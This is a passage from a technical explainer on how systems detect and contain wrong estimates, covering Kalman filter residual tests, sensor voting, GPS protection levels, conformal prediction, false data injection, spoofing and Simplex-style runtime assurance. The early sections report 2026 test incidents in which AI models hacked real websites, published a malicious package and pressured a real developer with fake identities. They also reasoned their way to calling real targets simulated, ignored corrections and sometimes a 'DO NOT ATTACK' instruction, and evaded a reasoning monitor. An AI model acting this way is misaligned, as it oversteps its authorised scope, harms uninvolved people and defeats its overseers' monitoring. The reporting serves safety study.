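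Several cases from 2026 are better documented. Anthropic was testing its Claude models' hacking skills on simulated company networks. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access. When Anthropic reviewed the transcripts, it found that a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. In a later review, it counted four incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner.

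In the first, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the fictional company it was supposed to attack, so it searched the internet, found a real website with the same name and broke into it, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). This is the same kind of mistake as assigning a radar echo to the wrong aircraft, because the model read the website's name correctly but the site belonged to someone else.

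In the second case, Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, published a malicious package in the public repository for Python software, apparently believing this was part of the simulation. The blogger thezvi reports in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* that the package was downloaded 15 times.

The false instruction helps to explain both cases. A model that is certain it has no internet access will conclude that every website it reaches is part of the exercise, however real it looks, because no evidence can change a prior of zero. But the instruction can't be the whole explanation. In a third incident, an internal Anthropic model had also received the wrong information, yet realised from the evidence that its target was real and stopped.

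### The incident at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its researchers had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off some safety filters to measure their full abilities. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions against outsiders. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5.

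In the most serious run, Mythos 5 failed to break into the simulated network it had been assigned. It then tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake identities to pressure the developer in charge to accept it. The developer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Mythos 5 had picked its targets based on coincidental matches in keywords and network records.

In August, AISI's researchers were still not sure how far Mythos 5 believed that it was in a fictional scenario, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The agent called the people it was attacking "personas", as if the test's designers had invented them, but it had also written that "GitHub is genuinely real", referring to the website that hosts the project.

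### Replaying the incident with the truth supplied

AISI (2026) published its findings in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. The full paper, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), describes a direct test of the explanation. An agent on a long task regularly replaces its full record with a summary and continues from that. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before the attack, replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, and added up to 16 clarifications. These stated or suggested that the developer was a real person with no connection to the test, and that the agent was on the real internet.

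They then let the model continue its task from each edited summary for up to 50 turns, with another program simulating the internet so that nobody could be harmed. Separately, after giving it each summary, they asked the model directly whether continuing would hurt a real person and whether it was within the limits of the test.

After about four of the clarifications, most of Mythos 5's answers were that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. Yet even with all 16 in place, it continued the attack, by either preparing it or carrying it out, in all 25 runs. This result would have been very unlikely if the true rate of continuing were below 86%.

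Giving Mythos 5 the facts alone had no visible effect on its attacks. When Järviniemi and colleagues also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", most of the attacks stopped, but the model still attacked in three of 25 runs, an alarming failure to follow a plain instruction.

### What the replay rules out

One way to test whether missing information caused a harm is to rerun the case with the true state as input. Uber's car would have braked if it had been given the woman's true path. Telling Mythos 5 the truth about the developer did not stop its attack, so by this test missing information was not the cause.

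A language model complicates the test because it can read in its summary that the developer is real and then reason its way to the opposite conclusion. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the developer was real. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which Mythos 5 took as a sign that the developer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files. Another, which is circular, was that the exercise must be solvable and no other route seemed to work, so the developer had to be part of it.

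All of these arguments led to the conclusion that the developer was simulated. Honest mistakes should sometimes point the other way. Mythos 5 also became more likely to call the developer simulated as it went further with the task, although the evidence did not support this. The formula for Bayesian estimation does not include the system's goal. If the goal affects the belief anyway, more evidence may not correct that belief.

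Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish a task, but say their evidence is indirect because they lacked details of the training.

Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the runs with an attack contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the other runs, the model may have had an accurate belief, as its answers to direct questions suggest, but not used it, in which case a better estimate would not have helped.

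### How far the result extends

Five other models, three from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, also continued the attack in circumstances where, when asked, they said it would harm a real person. The result depends partly on the question, since Järviniemi and colleagues found a clear gap between what models said and what they did in just three models, including Mythos 5, when they asked only whether the developer was real. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that in Anthropic's own replay, which started from one particular point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

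AISI also wrote 100 new simulated scenarios in which a model was given a hacking exercise with a specified target but could attack outsiders instead. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Developer | Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
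| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |

A low attack rate can reflect practical obstacles rather than principle. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, their reasoning mainly cited such obstacles, so an easier target might have raised their rates. The newer Anthropic models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, but they were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested for good conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

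A model in these experiments could also have correctly recognized that the developer was simulated, which would make its attack easier to excuse. In 89% of the new scenarios, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tools' results were fabricated, and the researchers therefore left it out of their main replay analysis. Mythos 5 did so in fewer than 10%, so correct suspicion is unlikely to explain most of its attacks. Besides, its original attack took place on the real internet.

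A false belief that suits an agent's goal can also mislead whoever is checking the agent. Many monitoring programs read an agent's reasoning to look for harmful plans. Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of the company's earlier incidents, because the model's reasoning presented the attack as part of a harmless exercise.

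## How a system can detect that its estimate is wrong

A system in use usually cannot compare its estimate with the true state. Engineers can calculate a filter's real error only in simulation or with an external reference, as *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) points out. The system has to compare the estimate with something else, such as its own prediction, another sensor or the document a claim came from, and it will miss an error that affects both sides of the comparison.

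| Check | What it compares | What triggers it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual test | A measurement and the system's prediction of it | A gap too large for the stated variances | Slow drift, and false data that fit the system's model |
| Voting | Several sensors that measure the same thing | One sensor far from the others | A fault that most of the sensors share |
| Protection level | The largest error that could go unnoticed and the largest acceptable one | The first exceeds the second | Faults outside the designers' assumptions |
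| Calibration | Stated confidence and past accuracy | A gap between them | Conditions missing from the test data |
| Out-of-distribution detection | A new input and the training data | An unusual input | Mistakes on ordinary-looking inputs |
| Conformal prediction | Possible answers and the system's past errors | Too many answers remain plausible | A change in conditions |
| Data age limit | The age of a record and a maximum | A record that is too old | Changes since a recent check |
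| Source check | A claim and the document behind it | A missing or contradictory source | Errors in the source |

### Residual tests

A Kalman filter predicts each measurement before it arrives. The difference between the two is the innovation:

innovation = measurement − prediction

The filter can also calculate how large the innovation should be, because the innovation's expected variance is the variance of the prediction plus the variance of the sensor. Dividing the squared innovation by this variance gives the normalised innovation squared (NIS). When the sensor measures several quantities at once, the innovation becomes a vector ν, the expected variance becomes a matrix S, and NIS = νᵀS⁻¹ν.

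If the filter's models are right and the noise follows a bell curve, the normalized innovation squared (NIS) follows a chi-squared distribution, whose shape depends only on the number of quantities measured. Trackers use this distribution to set a threshold and reject measurements whose NIS exceeds it, a step called gating. The threshold that accepts 95% of valid measurements is 3.84 for one quantity and 5.99 for two. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) analyses gating in detail.

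In the earlier radar example, the filter predicted 1,000 m with a variance of 100, and the radar measured 1,030 m with a variance of 300:

NIS = 30² / (100 + 300) = 2.25

This is below 3.84, so the filter accepts the measurement. The overconfident filter, with its prediction variance wrongly set to 1, gets 900/301, or 2.99, and also accepts it. The test does not detect the wrong setting because sensor noise makes up most of the expected variance in both cases.

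Averaging the NIS over many readings is more revealing than checking a single one. According to *Invariant Extended Kalman Filtering Using Two Position Receivers for Extended Pose Estimation* (2021), the average per measured quantity should be close to 1. A higher value means the filter is overconfident or its estimates are biased, and a lower one means it overstates its uncertainty. If the object stood still at 1,030 m, the overconfident filter's NIS would average about 4 over ten readings, far above the 95% limit of 1.83.

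A slow drift can pass even this test. Suppose an object stands still while a fault makes the radar's reading grow by 1 m every second, and the filter takes one reading a second with a steady gain of 0.25. The filter follows the drift and lags about 4 m behind it. This lag adds only 16/400, or 0.04, to the average NIS, and it would take thousands of readings to distinguish 1.04 from 1. After ten minutes the estimate is almost 600 m wrong. Averaging the innovations themselves, with their signs, would reveal the lag after about 100 readings. But if the filter also estimates speed, its speed estimate will come to match the drift, and the lag will disappear.

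A large innovation, the difference between a measurement and its predicted value, does not show which of the two is wrong. At Dhahran, the Patriot's computer discarded a genuine echo because its prediction had shifted. A tracker that rejects several measurements in a row should treat the rejections as evidence that its prediction is wrong.

Gating also makes a filter harder to monitor, because it discards the worst disagreements and so makes the accepted measurements look better than they should. For two measured quantities and a 95% gate, Or calculates that the average NIS falls from 2 to about 1.69. If the tracker also picks the closest of ten candidate echoes, the average drops to 0.19. In a crowded sky, a tracker can therefore show excellent agreement just because it always picks the echo that agrees best.

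Some filters adjust their own noise settings until the average NIS reaches a target value. In 1,200 simulated runs, a filter with a target of 2 instead of the corrected 1.69 ended up with a sensor variance about 20% too low. It then accepted 91% of valid measurements, compared with 94% for a filter with the corrected target.

### Voting and dissimilar sensors

With two sensors, a system can tell that one is wrong but not which one. The redesigned 737 MAX software therefore switches itself off when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagree. With a third sensor, a system can keep operating when one fails. If three sensors read 5°, 6° and 26°, a voting system uses the middle value, 6°, rather than the average, which is about 12°. It ignores the third sensor if its readings stay too far from the others.

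Voting assumes that most of the sensors are right. In November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed off the French coast near Perpignan during a test flight, killing all seven people on board. Water had frozen inside two of its three angle-of-attack sensors, and both stuck at almost the same angle, so a simple majority vote would have rejected the working sensor. The blockage disabled the aircraft's protection against stalling.

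Adding a fourth identical sensor would not help much if water that affects the others could also reach it. Protection against common-cause failure requires sensors that differ in characteristics such as physical principle, software, power supply and maintenance schedule. If two sensors share even a small fraction of their false alarms, the second loses most of its value.

Different types of sensors are harder to compare than identical ones because they seldom measure exactly the same thing. An aircraft's air-pressure sensors give its speed through the air, while satellite navigation gives its speed over the ground. The two speeds can differ by 100 knots in a strong wind, so comparing them reveals only errors larger than the uncertainty about the wind. Designers have to choose between identical sensors, which they can compare closely, and different ones, which are less likely to fail together.

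### Protection levels in satellite navigation

A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of radio signals. It needs four satellites because it has to solve for three coordinates and the error of its own clock. A fifth lets it test whether all five measurements agree, and a sixth usually lets it identify and exclude a faulty one.

Aircraft receivers use these spare measurements to calculate a protection level, a bound on the position error:

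1. For each satellite, the receiver calculates how far a fault in that satellite's signal could move the position without failing the agreement test.
2. It takes the largest of these distances and adds a margin for ordinary noise. The result is the protection level.
3. It compares the protection level with the alert limit, the largest error that is safe for the current phase of flight.
4. If the protection level exceeds the alert limit, it warns the crew not to rely on satellite navigation for that phase.

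Where ground stations monitor the satellites and broadcast corrections, the receiver can use a simpler formula, in which the vertical protection level is 5.33 times the standard deviation of the vertical error. If the error follows a bell curve, it exceeds this level about once in ten million cases. The protection level must stay within the alert limit, which is 35 m for one common type of approach. With a standard deviation of 5 m, the protection level is about 27 m and the approach can go ahead. At 7 m, it is about 37 m and the receiver withdraws the service, even though the actual error may be only 1 m.

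A satellite navigation receiver cannot measure its actual position error, so it stops reporting a position when it can no longer rule out a dangerously large error. This can happen simply because the satellites are bunched in one part of the sky. A similar rule might have helped on *Gettysburg* if the ship's displays had marked IFF as unavailable when it failed.

The protection level is reliable only if its assumptions about faults hold. The basic method assumes that at most one satellite is faulty at a time. If a transmitter on the ground imitates all the satellites consistently, the signals agree and the protection level can stay small while the position is miles off.

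### Calibration of image detectors

A neural network that detects objects in images gives each detection a confidence score. The scores are calibrated if about 90% of the detections scored at 90% are real, and likewise for every other score. The experimental Air Force targeting system was badly calibrated because its confidence was far higher than its accuracy. Engineers measure calibration on labelled images and can fit a correction, but the correction may fail on images that differ from those.

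In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) built a detector that applies the threshold rule for acting on a warning to each object in an image. It keeps an object if the probability that the object is real is at least 1/(1 + λ), where λ is the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss. They fitted the probabilities on 21,831 driving images. On other images from the same collection, the average gap between probability and accuracy was 0.11 percentage points. On foggy images from a different collection, 17% of the detections given a probability of about 9% were real. Setting λ to 10 puts the threshold at about 9%, so the system would discard some objects that it should keep.

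A simpler test used one confidence cutoff, set on clear daytime images so that an unmodified detector would miss no more than 20% of objects. At night the detector missed 28% to 36%. Lower cutoffs brought the misses back to 20% but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, depending on the conditions, which is too many for a car to brake for each one. No cutoff would have found every object, because the detector gave no usable response to 11% to 18% of them.

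To choose a cutoff for each kind of weather, the system must also identify the weather. Taylor and colleagues tried to estimate it from the camera alone, but their estimators could not reliably identify fog. A check that depends on an estimated condition can fail in the same conditions as the detector.

A system can treat flickering detections as a warning that its estimate may be wrong, even if it doesn't know the weather. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports that fog and the height of the sun had the largest effect on several detectors, and that on a rainy night the detectors' confidence fluctuated from one distance to the next. Uber's software in Tempe could have treated its changing labels for the pedestrian as the same kind of warning.

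### Inputs unlike the training data

A detector trained on a fixed list of classes may miss or mislabel an object whose class is not on the list. *Detecting What Matters* (2025) gives the examples of a dead animal on the road and an object flying towards the car. Out-of-distribution detection is meant to recognise such objects by comparing each input with the training data.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish three kinds of monitor and built one of each for software that finds the runway in a landing aircraft's camera image:

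- An operating-conditions monitor checks that the aircraft is where the designers expected it to be, between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and within set angles.
- An input monitor measures four properties of the image, including brightness and colour saturation, and rejects the image if any of them is extreme compared with the training images.
- A model monitor looks at values inside the neural network and rejects a detection if they fall outside the range seen in correct detections during training.

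They trained a small detector on 6,410 synthetic images and prepared a test set of 2,212 images of 79 other runways. They also made 15 degraded versions of each test image, with fog, blur, noise and other changes at three strengths. The first monitor can't detect these changes because they don't alter the aircraft's recorded position. The second can detect a change in brightness, but it might miss a vehicle on the runway that hardly affects any of the four properties. The third can catch a mistake on an ordinary-looking image if the mistake leaves unusual values inside the network.

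The operating-conditions monitor would get the aircraft's position from a source such as GPS. If an airline installed camera-based landing as a backup for lost GPS, this monitor would fail when the crew needed the backup.

Out-of-distribution monitors also raise false alarms. If each of the four image checks rejects 1% of ordinary images, together they could reject up to 4%, or one image a second from a camera that takes 25 a second. Designers can require several rejections in a row, but this delays the warning. Dario and colleagues therefore score a monitor on both the dangerous images and the safe images it rejects.

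These monitors measure how unfamiliar an input is rather than whether the system has made an error, and a system can interpret an unfamiliar input correctly or a familiar one incorrectly. But accuracy can fall very low when the whole setting is unfamiliar. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested eight families of detectors, all trained on civilian images, on 3,316 frames of people and vehicles at military sites. The frames, taken by ground cameras in snowy Norway and drones in France, had never been public, so no detector could have trained on them.

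The score was average precision, which combines missed objects and false alarms and is 100% for a perfect detector. The best detector reached 29.7% on the ground images and 27.1% on the drone images. On small objects seen from a drone, none reached 10% under a stricter standard for box position. Extra training on civilian drone images improved scores on the drone images but lowered them on the ground images.

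These scores somewhat overstate the danger, because a detector lost marks if it found a tank but left the gun barrel outside the box it drew. They also understate it, because all vehicles were merged into one class and a detector could get full marks without distinguishing a tank from a family car. Liezenga and colleagues did not test large models that handle both images and text, which may do better.

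### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction turns a single answer into a set of answers, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. The designer chooses an acceptable error rate α and collects n labelled calibration cases that the model did not train on. For each case, a score s measures how badly the model's answer fits the truth. The method sorts these scores and takes q, the score in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new input X, the set C(X) contains every answer whose score is no higher than q. The guarantee for the true answer Y is:

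P(Y is in C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

The conformal prediction guarantee holds if the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally probable. *Provably Guaranteed Polytopic Uncertainty Quantification for SLAM* (2026) states the result in this form. With 99 calibration cases and an allowed error rate α of 10%, the threshold q is the 90th lowest calibration score. The new case is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100, so there is a 90% chance that its score is no higher than q. This argument does not depend on the quality of the model, though a poor model produces larger prediction sets.

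The guarantee is an average over all cases and over the choice of calibration data, so it can hold even when the method fails completely on a rare class. If 95% of the aircraft are airliners and 5% are fighters, a method could meet a 95% guarantee by covering every airliner and no fighter. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that the guarantee failed when the mix of classes changed, even though the images within each class did not. The mix of aircraft in the sky changes in this way at the start of a war.

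Very small error rates also require a lot of data. With α at one in a million, the formula can't exclude any answer without at least 999,999 calibration cases, and nobody has that many examples of real missile attacks.

Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, applied conformal prediction to the boxes that a detector draws around objects in three driving datasets. They allowed a 10% error rate for each of a box's four coordinates, which guarantees that at least 60% of whole boxes are right. Over 100 random splits of the data, between 69% and 75% were right. When they widened each box according to how uncertain the detector was about it, average overlap with the true box rose from 75% to 80% on one dataset and from 45% to 51% on another, while coverage fell by two or three percentage points.

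On one of the three datasets, the detector had trained on images from a different collection, but the calibration and test cases both came from that dataset. The experiment therefore shows that conformal prediction can tolerate a poorly matched detector, though it does not test a car calibrated in one place and driven in another. A box drawn around a detected object also does not protect a pedestrian whom the detector misses altogether.

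Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, calibrated an image classifier for 90% coverage on clean photographs, then tested it on photographs with added noise, blur, fog and other damage.

| Damage to the images | Share of sets containing the right label | Average labels per set | Labels needed for 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 79% | 2.7 | 11 |
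| Moderate | 59% | 3.3 | 80 |
| Severe | 30% | 3.3 | 339 |

The prediction sets hardly grew as the images got worse, so a user who watched only their size would have had almost no warning. Correia and Louizos restored much of the coverage by giving more weight to calibration cases that resembled the new images. On severely damaged images, one version of their method reached 84% coverage, but with about 266 labels per set. A set that large reflects the uncertainty but is of little use for choosing an action. The method also needs sample images from the new conditions, and the main experiments used 300.

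Coverage does not always fall so far. In *Beyond Confidence* (2025), a camera classifier's coverage stayed at about 91% in heavy simulated fog, and coverage for laser-sensor data stayed above 84.5% under every kind of disturbance tested. Engineers would have to measure the loss of coverage for their own sensors and conditions, because they cannot predict it from the formula.

### False data that fit the model

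An attacker can look for errors that the checks will miss, as Liu, Ning and Reiter showed for electricity grids in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*. A grid's control centre estimates the state of the network from many meters and discards readings that disagree with the rest.

In a simple case, two lines feed power into a junction, with a meter on each line and a third meter measuring the total. The meters read 3, 5 and 8. If someone changes the first reading to 4, the sum no longer matches the total and the control centre can detect a fault. If someone also changes the total to 9, the readings match again, so this check does not reveal that the estimate is wrong.

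The general argument, which *Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks* (2018) sets out, takes one line of algebra. Let z be the list of readings, x̂ the estimated state, and H the matrix that converts a state into the readings it should produce. The residual is z − Hx̂. Suppose the readings change by Hc, which is exactly the change that a real shift c in the state would cause. The estimate then moves to x̂ + c, and the new residual is:

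(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The false data leave the residual unchanged, so no test on the residual can detect them, however low the threshold. This form of the argument applies to linear models. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) shows that false data can also pass residual tests in the more realistic nonlinear model of an alternating-current grid.

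*Graph-based Cyber Security Analysis of State Estimation in Smart Power Grid* (2016) explains that such an attack usually requires changing several meters together, although a few are enough in some parts of a network. Defenders can take advantage of this by securing enough meters to determine the whole state, since any false shift would then have to alter at least one secured reading. In the junction example, securing any two of the three meters is enough.

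Accidents can have the same effect. The misaligned Tor-M1 near Tehran produced an internally consistent picture, but checking it against a single landmark in a known position would have exposed the error.

### Decoys and adversarial images

A decoy is a real object that an enemy has made to look like something else, such as an inflatable tank. The sensor measures it correctly, so a residual test does not detect the deception. Defenders look for a property that is hard to copy. An inflatable tank may look real in a photograph but give off no engine heat, and a light decoy released with a warhead slows down sooner than the warhead when both enter the atmosphere. Waiting for the atmosphere to separate them leaves less time to intercept the warhead.

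An attacker can create an adversarial image by altering a picture, or putting a pattern on a real object, so that a neural network mislabels it although a person would notice nothing wrong. Dario and colleagues count the resulting mistakes among the errors that can occur on inputs resembling the training data, so a monitor of brightness or contrast will probably miss them. Training on altered examples makes a network harder to fool in the ways the designers tried. Comparing the camera with radar helps more generally, because a printed pattern that changes the camera's label does not change the distance and speed that radar measures. This comparison does not help if the software lets the camera's label overrule the radar.

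Testing a monitor against fixed examples can give defenders too much confidence. An attacker who knows how the monitor works can search for inputs that deceive both it and the classifier, so a fair test has to let the attacker adapt.

### Interference with satellite navigation

Satellite navigation signals are very weak after travelling more than 20,000 km, so a transmitter on the ground can easily overpower them. Jamming blocks the signals, and the receiver normally detects the loss, but if spoofing replaces them with false ones, the receiver may keep reporting a precise but wrong position.

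In April 2026, about 900 flights a day were experiencing GPS interference, according to a researcher who tracks it, cited in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026). False positions set off "pull up" warnings in aircraft flying at safe heights and moved aircraft by miles on cockpit maps. The false signal can also reach an aircraft's clocks and weather radar, which makes it a common-cause failure. The head of an international pilots' association feared that crews were getting used to the alarms and would stop trusting them. Pilots sometimes have to switch off the terrain warning, which leaves them without it if they really are flying towards a mountain.

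Aircraft can usually cope with losing GPS if they have another way to navigate. In November 2026, around 50 aircraft over the Netherlands lost reliable GPS for about 20 minutes. Seven bound for Schiphol reported problems but landed safely using other systems, according to IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026). Dutch air traffic control thought the cause was probably jamming, so the incident provides little evidence about how crews would cope with a convincing false position.

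An inertial navigation system is a good check on GPS spoofing because it measures the aircraft's own acceleration and rotation and receives no outside signal. Its position error typically grows by about a nautical mile an hour. A sudden jump in the GPS position will stand out against the inertial position, but a false GPS position that moves away slowly enough can stay within the inertial system's error. If the aircraft also uses GPS to correct the inertial system, the false position gradually corrupts the inertial position too.

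Other defences examine the signal itself. Real satellites are spread across the sky, so a receiver with several antennas can flag possible spoofing if every signal arrives from the same direction. Digital signatures can prove that a navigation message came from the satellite operator, although an attacker can record a genuine signal and rebroadcast it with a delay. Ground-based monitoring can warn crews before they enter an affected area. *GAO Flags FAA Jamming, Spoofing Gaps* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has no continuous monitoring for such threats to aviation communications. GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* concluded that the FAA needs to do more.

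Interference rises and falls with particular wars, so the rate from one year is a poor guide to the next. In *Battle To Control GPS And Radio Signals Raises Civilian Safety Concerns*, Gaur reports an estimate by the UN's disarmament research institute that spoofing in civil aviation rose by 500% between January and August 2024. In early 2026, the war with Iran brought the highest concentration of jamming at sea on record.

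### Data age and source records

For a moving object, the maximum useful age of a position measurement is roughly the acceptable error divided by the object's speed. If an air defence crew can accept an error of 500 m and a jet flies at 250 m/s, a position report becomes useless after two seconds unless the system predicts how far the jet has moved since. For a building, the limit depends on how often such buildings change use.

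An age limit on a database entry works only if it applies to the date of the evidence behind the entry, because the dates of the last edit and last review do not show how old the information is. At Minab, a "last reviewed" date would have made a wrong record look current. Checking the age of the evidence would not have been enough either, because even the old images reportedly used for the strike should have shown the school. The age limit should therefore prompt someone to compare the entry with a new, independent source.

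Recorded sources make such a comparison possible. Each claim in a report should carry a link to the passage it relies on, the passage's date, and a note saying whether a person or a program drew the conclusion. For text from a language model, the easiest check is whether the cited document exists, which software can do automatically. The second is whether the passage supports the claim. This takes a careful reader or another model, though a model trained on similar data may miss the same mistake. The second check would probably have caught the false report about the Chinese ship, because its key claim concerned a cargo manifest that someone could have opened.

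Source records also show when several reports trace back to a single chatbot answer. Asking a model the same question several times is a weaker test. It can catch invented details, which often change from one answer to the next, but it misses mistakes that the model makes consistently.

A software agent that continues its work from a summary should likewise keep the original logs and check them before any step it can't undo. Checking the logs can correct a false belief, but it doesn't ensure that the agent will act on the truth. Mythos 5, for example, continued its attack from a corrected summary.

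## Limiting what a wrong estimate can do

Every check on an estimate misses some errors, so designers also have to limit the harm that an undetected error can cause. They can let a simpler controller take over, or restrict what the system may do until it has better evidence. Both approaches can keep the system from doing its job. A car that brakes whenever its estimate is uncertain makes little progress, and an air defence battery that holds its fire may let a missile through.

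### A trusted controller in reserve

Runtime assurance means checking a system's actions while it operates and replacing the unsafe ones. Its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, has three parts. An advanced controller does the normal work, and may be a neural network or other software too complex to verify fully. A backup controller can do only something simple, such as braking, but engineers have good reason to trust it. A monitor switches control to the backup before recovery becomes impossible. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car, which has a second steering wheel and set of brakes.

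Simplex is attractive because it lets engineers improve the advanced controller without proving the whole system safe again. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it for systems that learn, because testing and verification before use cannot cover every situation such a system will encounter. New controllers sometimes fail. A YFQ-42 combat drone crashed in April 2026, and its maker's president told Aviation Week that the cause was a glitch in a newly designed, high-performance autopilot.

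### When to switch

The monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 mph. The car has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. The monitor therefore has to check whether the backup could still keep the car safe after one more step by the advanced controller.

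For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the advanced controller may stay in charge as long as:

d − e > v × T + v² / (2a)

Here d is the estimated distance to the obstacle, e the largest error expected in that estimate, v the speed, T the delay before the brakes act (including the wait for the monitor's next check) and a the braking deceleration. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², the right-hand side is 10 + 28.6, or about 39 m.

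Suppose the estimated distance is 10 m too long and the designers have set e to zero. The car starts braking 10 m too late and hits the obstacle at about 43 km/h. With e set to 10 m, it stops just in time. When the estimate is correct, the same margin makes the car stop 10 m sooner than it needs to.

More complex systems need more elaborate tests. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), conditions that engineers work out in advance take little computing but can be too strict. The alternative is to simulate the backup manoeuvre repeatedly during operation, which takes more computing and depends on an accurate forecast. The monitor also needs a rule for handing control back, or it may switch back and forth near the limit.

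### When both controllers share the error

The margin e protects against small errors in the estimated distance to an obstacle. It does not help if the software has lost track of the obstacle altogether and both controllers rely on that software, because neither can respond to it.

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, prove a version of this. Their car has a learned obstacle detector and a safety layer that finds obstacles separately, from the geometry of laser readings. If only the learned detector fails, the safety layer stops the car. Now suppose the safety layer also takes data from an earlier processing step that feeds the learned detector. When that step and the detector are both faulty:

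chance of unsafe action = f₁ × f₃

f₁ is the chance that a fault in the detector leads to an unsafe action, and f₃ is the chance that the fault in the earlier step also corrupts the safety layer. If these are 90% and 50%, the chance is 45%. Without the shared step, it would be zero.

The safety layer may still use learned outputs that do not feed the obstacle detector, such as the position of the lane markings. Bansal and colleagues measured the benefit in a driving simulator. They made the learned detector miss a parked obstacle and ran each design ten times.

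| Design | Crashes, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| With safety layer | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| With safety layer that also uses lane markings | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The basic safety layer prevented every crash, but it also stopped the car for obstacles that were not in its way. Adding lane information removed most of these stops.

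The guarantee assumes that every sensor works and every obstacle is stationary, so it would not have covered the woman crossing the road in Tempe. Both layers use the laser sensor, so a fault in it could blind both. The lane-marking and learned obstacle detections also come from one neural network, so bad weather might degrade both, although Bansal and colleagues treat them as independent. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) recommends that designers check for such shared dependencies in power supplies, processors, timing and memory as well as in sensors.

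### Automatic ground collision avoidance

US F-16 fighters have used a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), since late 2014. The pilot takes the place of the advanced controller. The software uses navigation data and a digital terrain map to predict the path of one recovery manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a 5g pull-up. If that path would come too close to the ground, the software flies the manoeuvre.

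In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9g. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. According to Hobbs and colleagues, one pilot thought a single false "fly-up", a sudden climb when no collision was coming, would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that the software would not annoy pilots if it waited until less than 1.5 seconds remained before recovery became impossible.

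Auto GCAS works partly because the things that disable a pilot, such as high g-forces or disorientation, do not affect the navigation system. Its estimate can still be wrong, and if the inertial navigation failed, the software might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore tests the equipment it depends on, stays off if any of it has failed, and lets the pilot interrupt a manoeuvre. The original MCAS on the 737 MAX did not check its sensor in this way.

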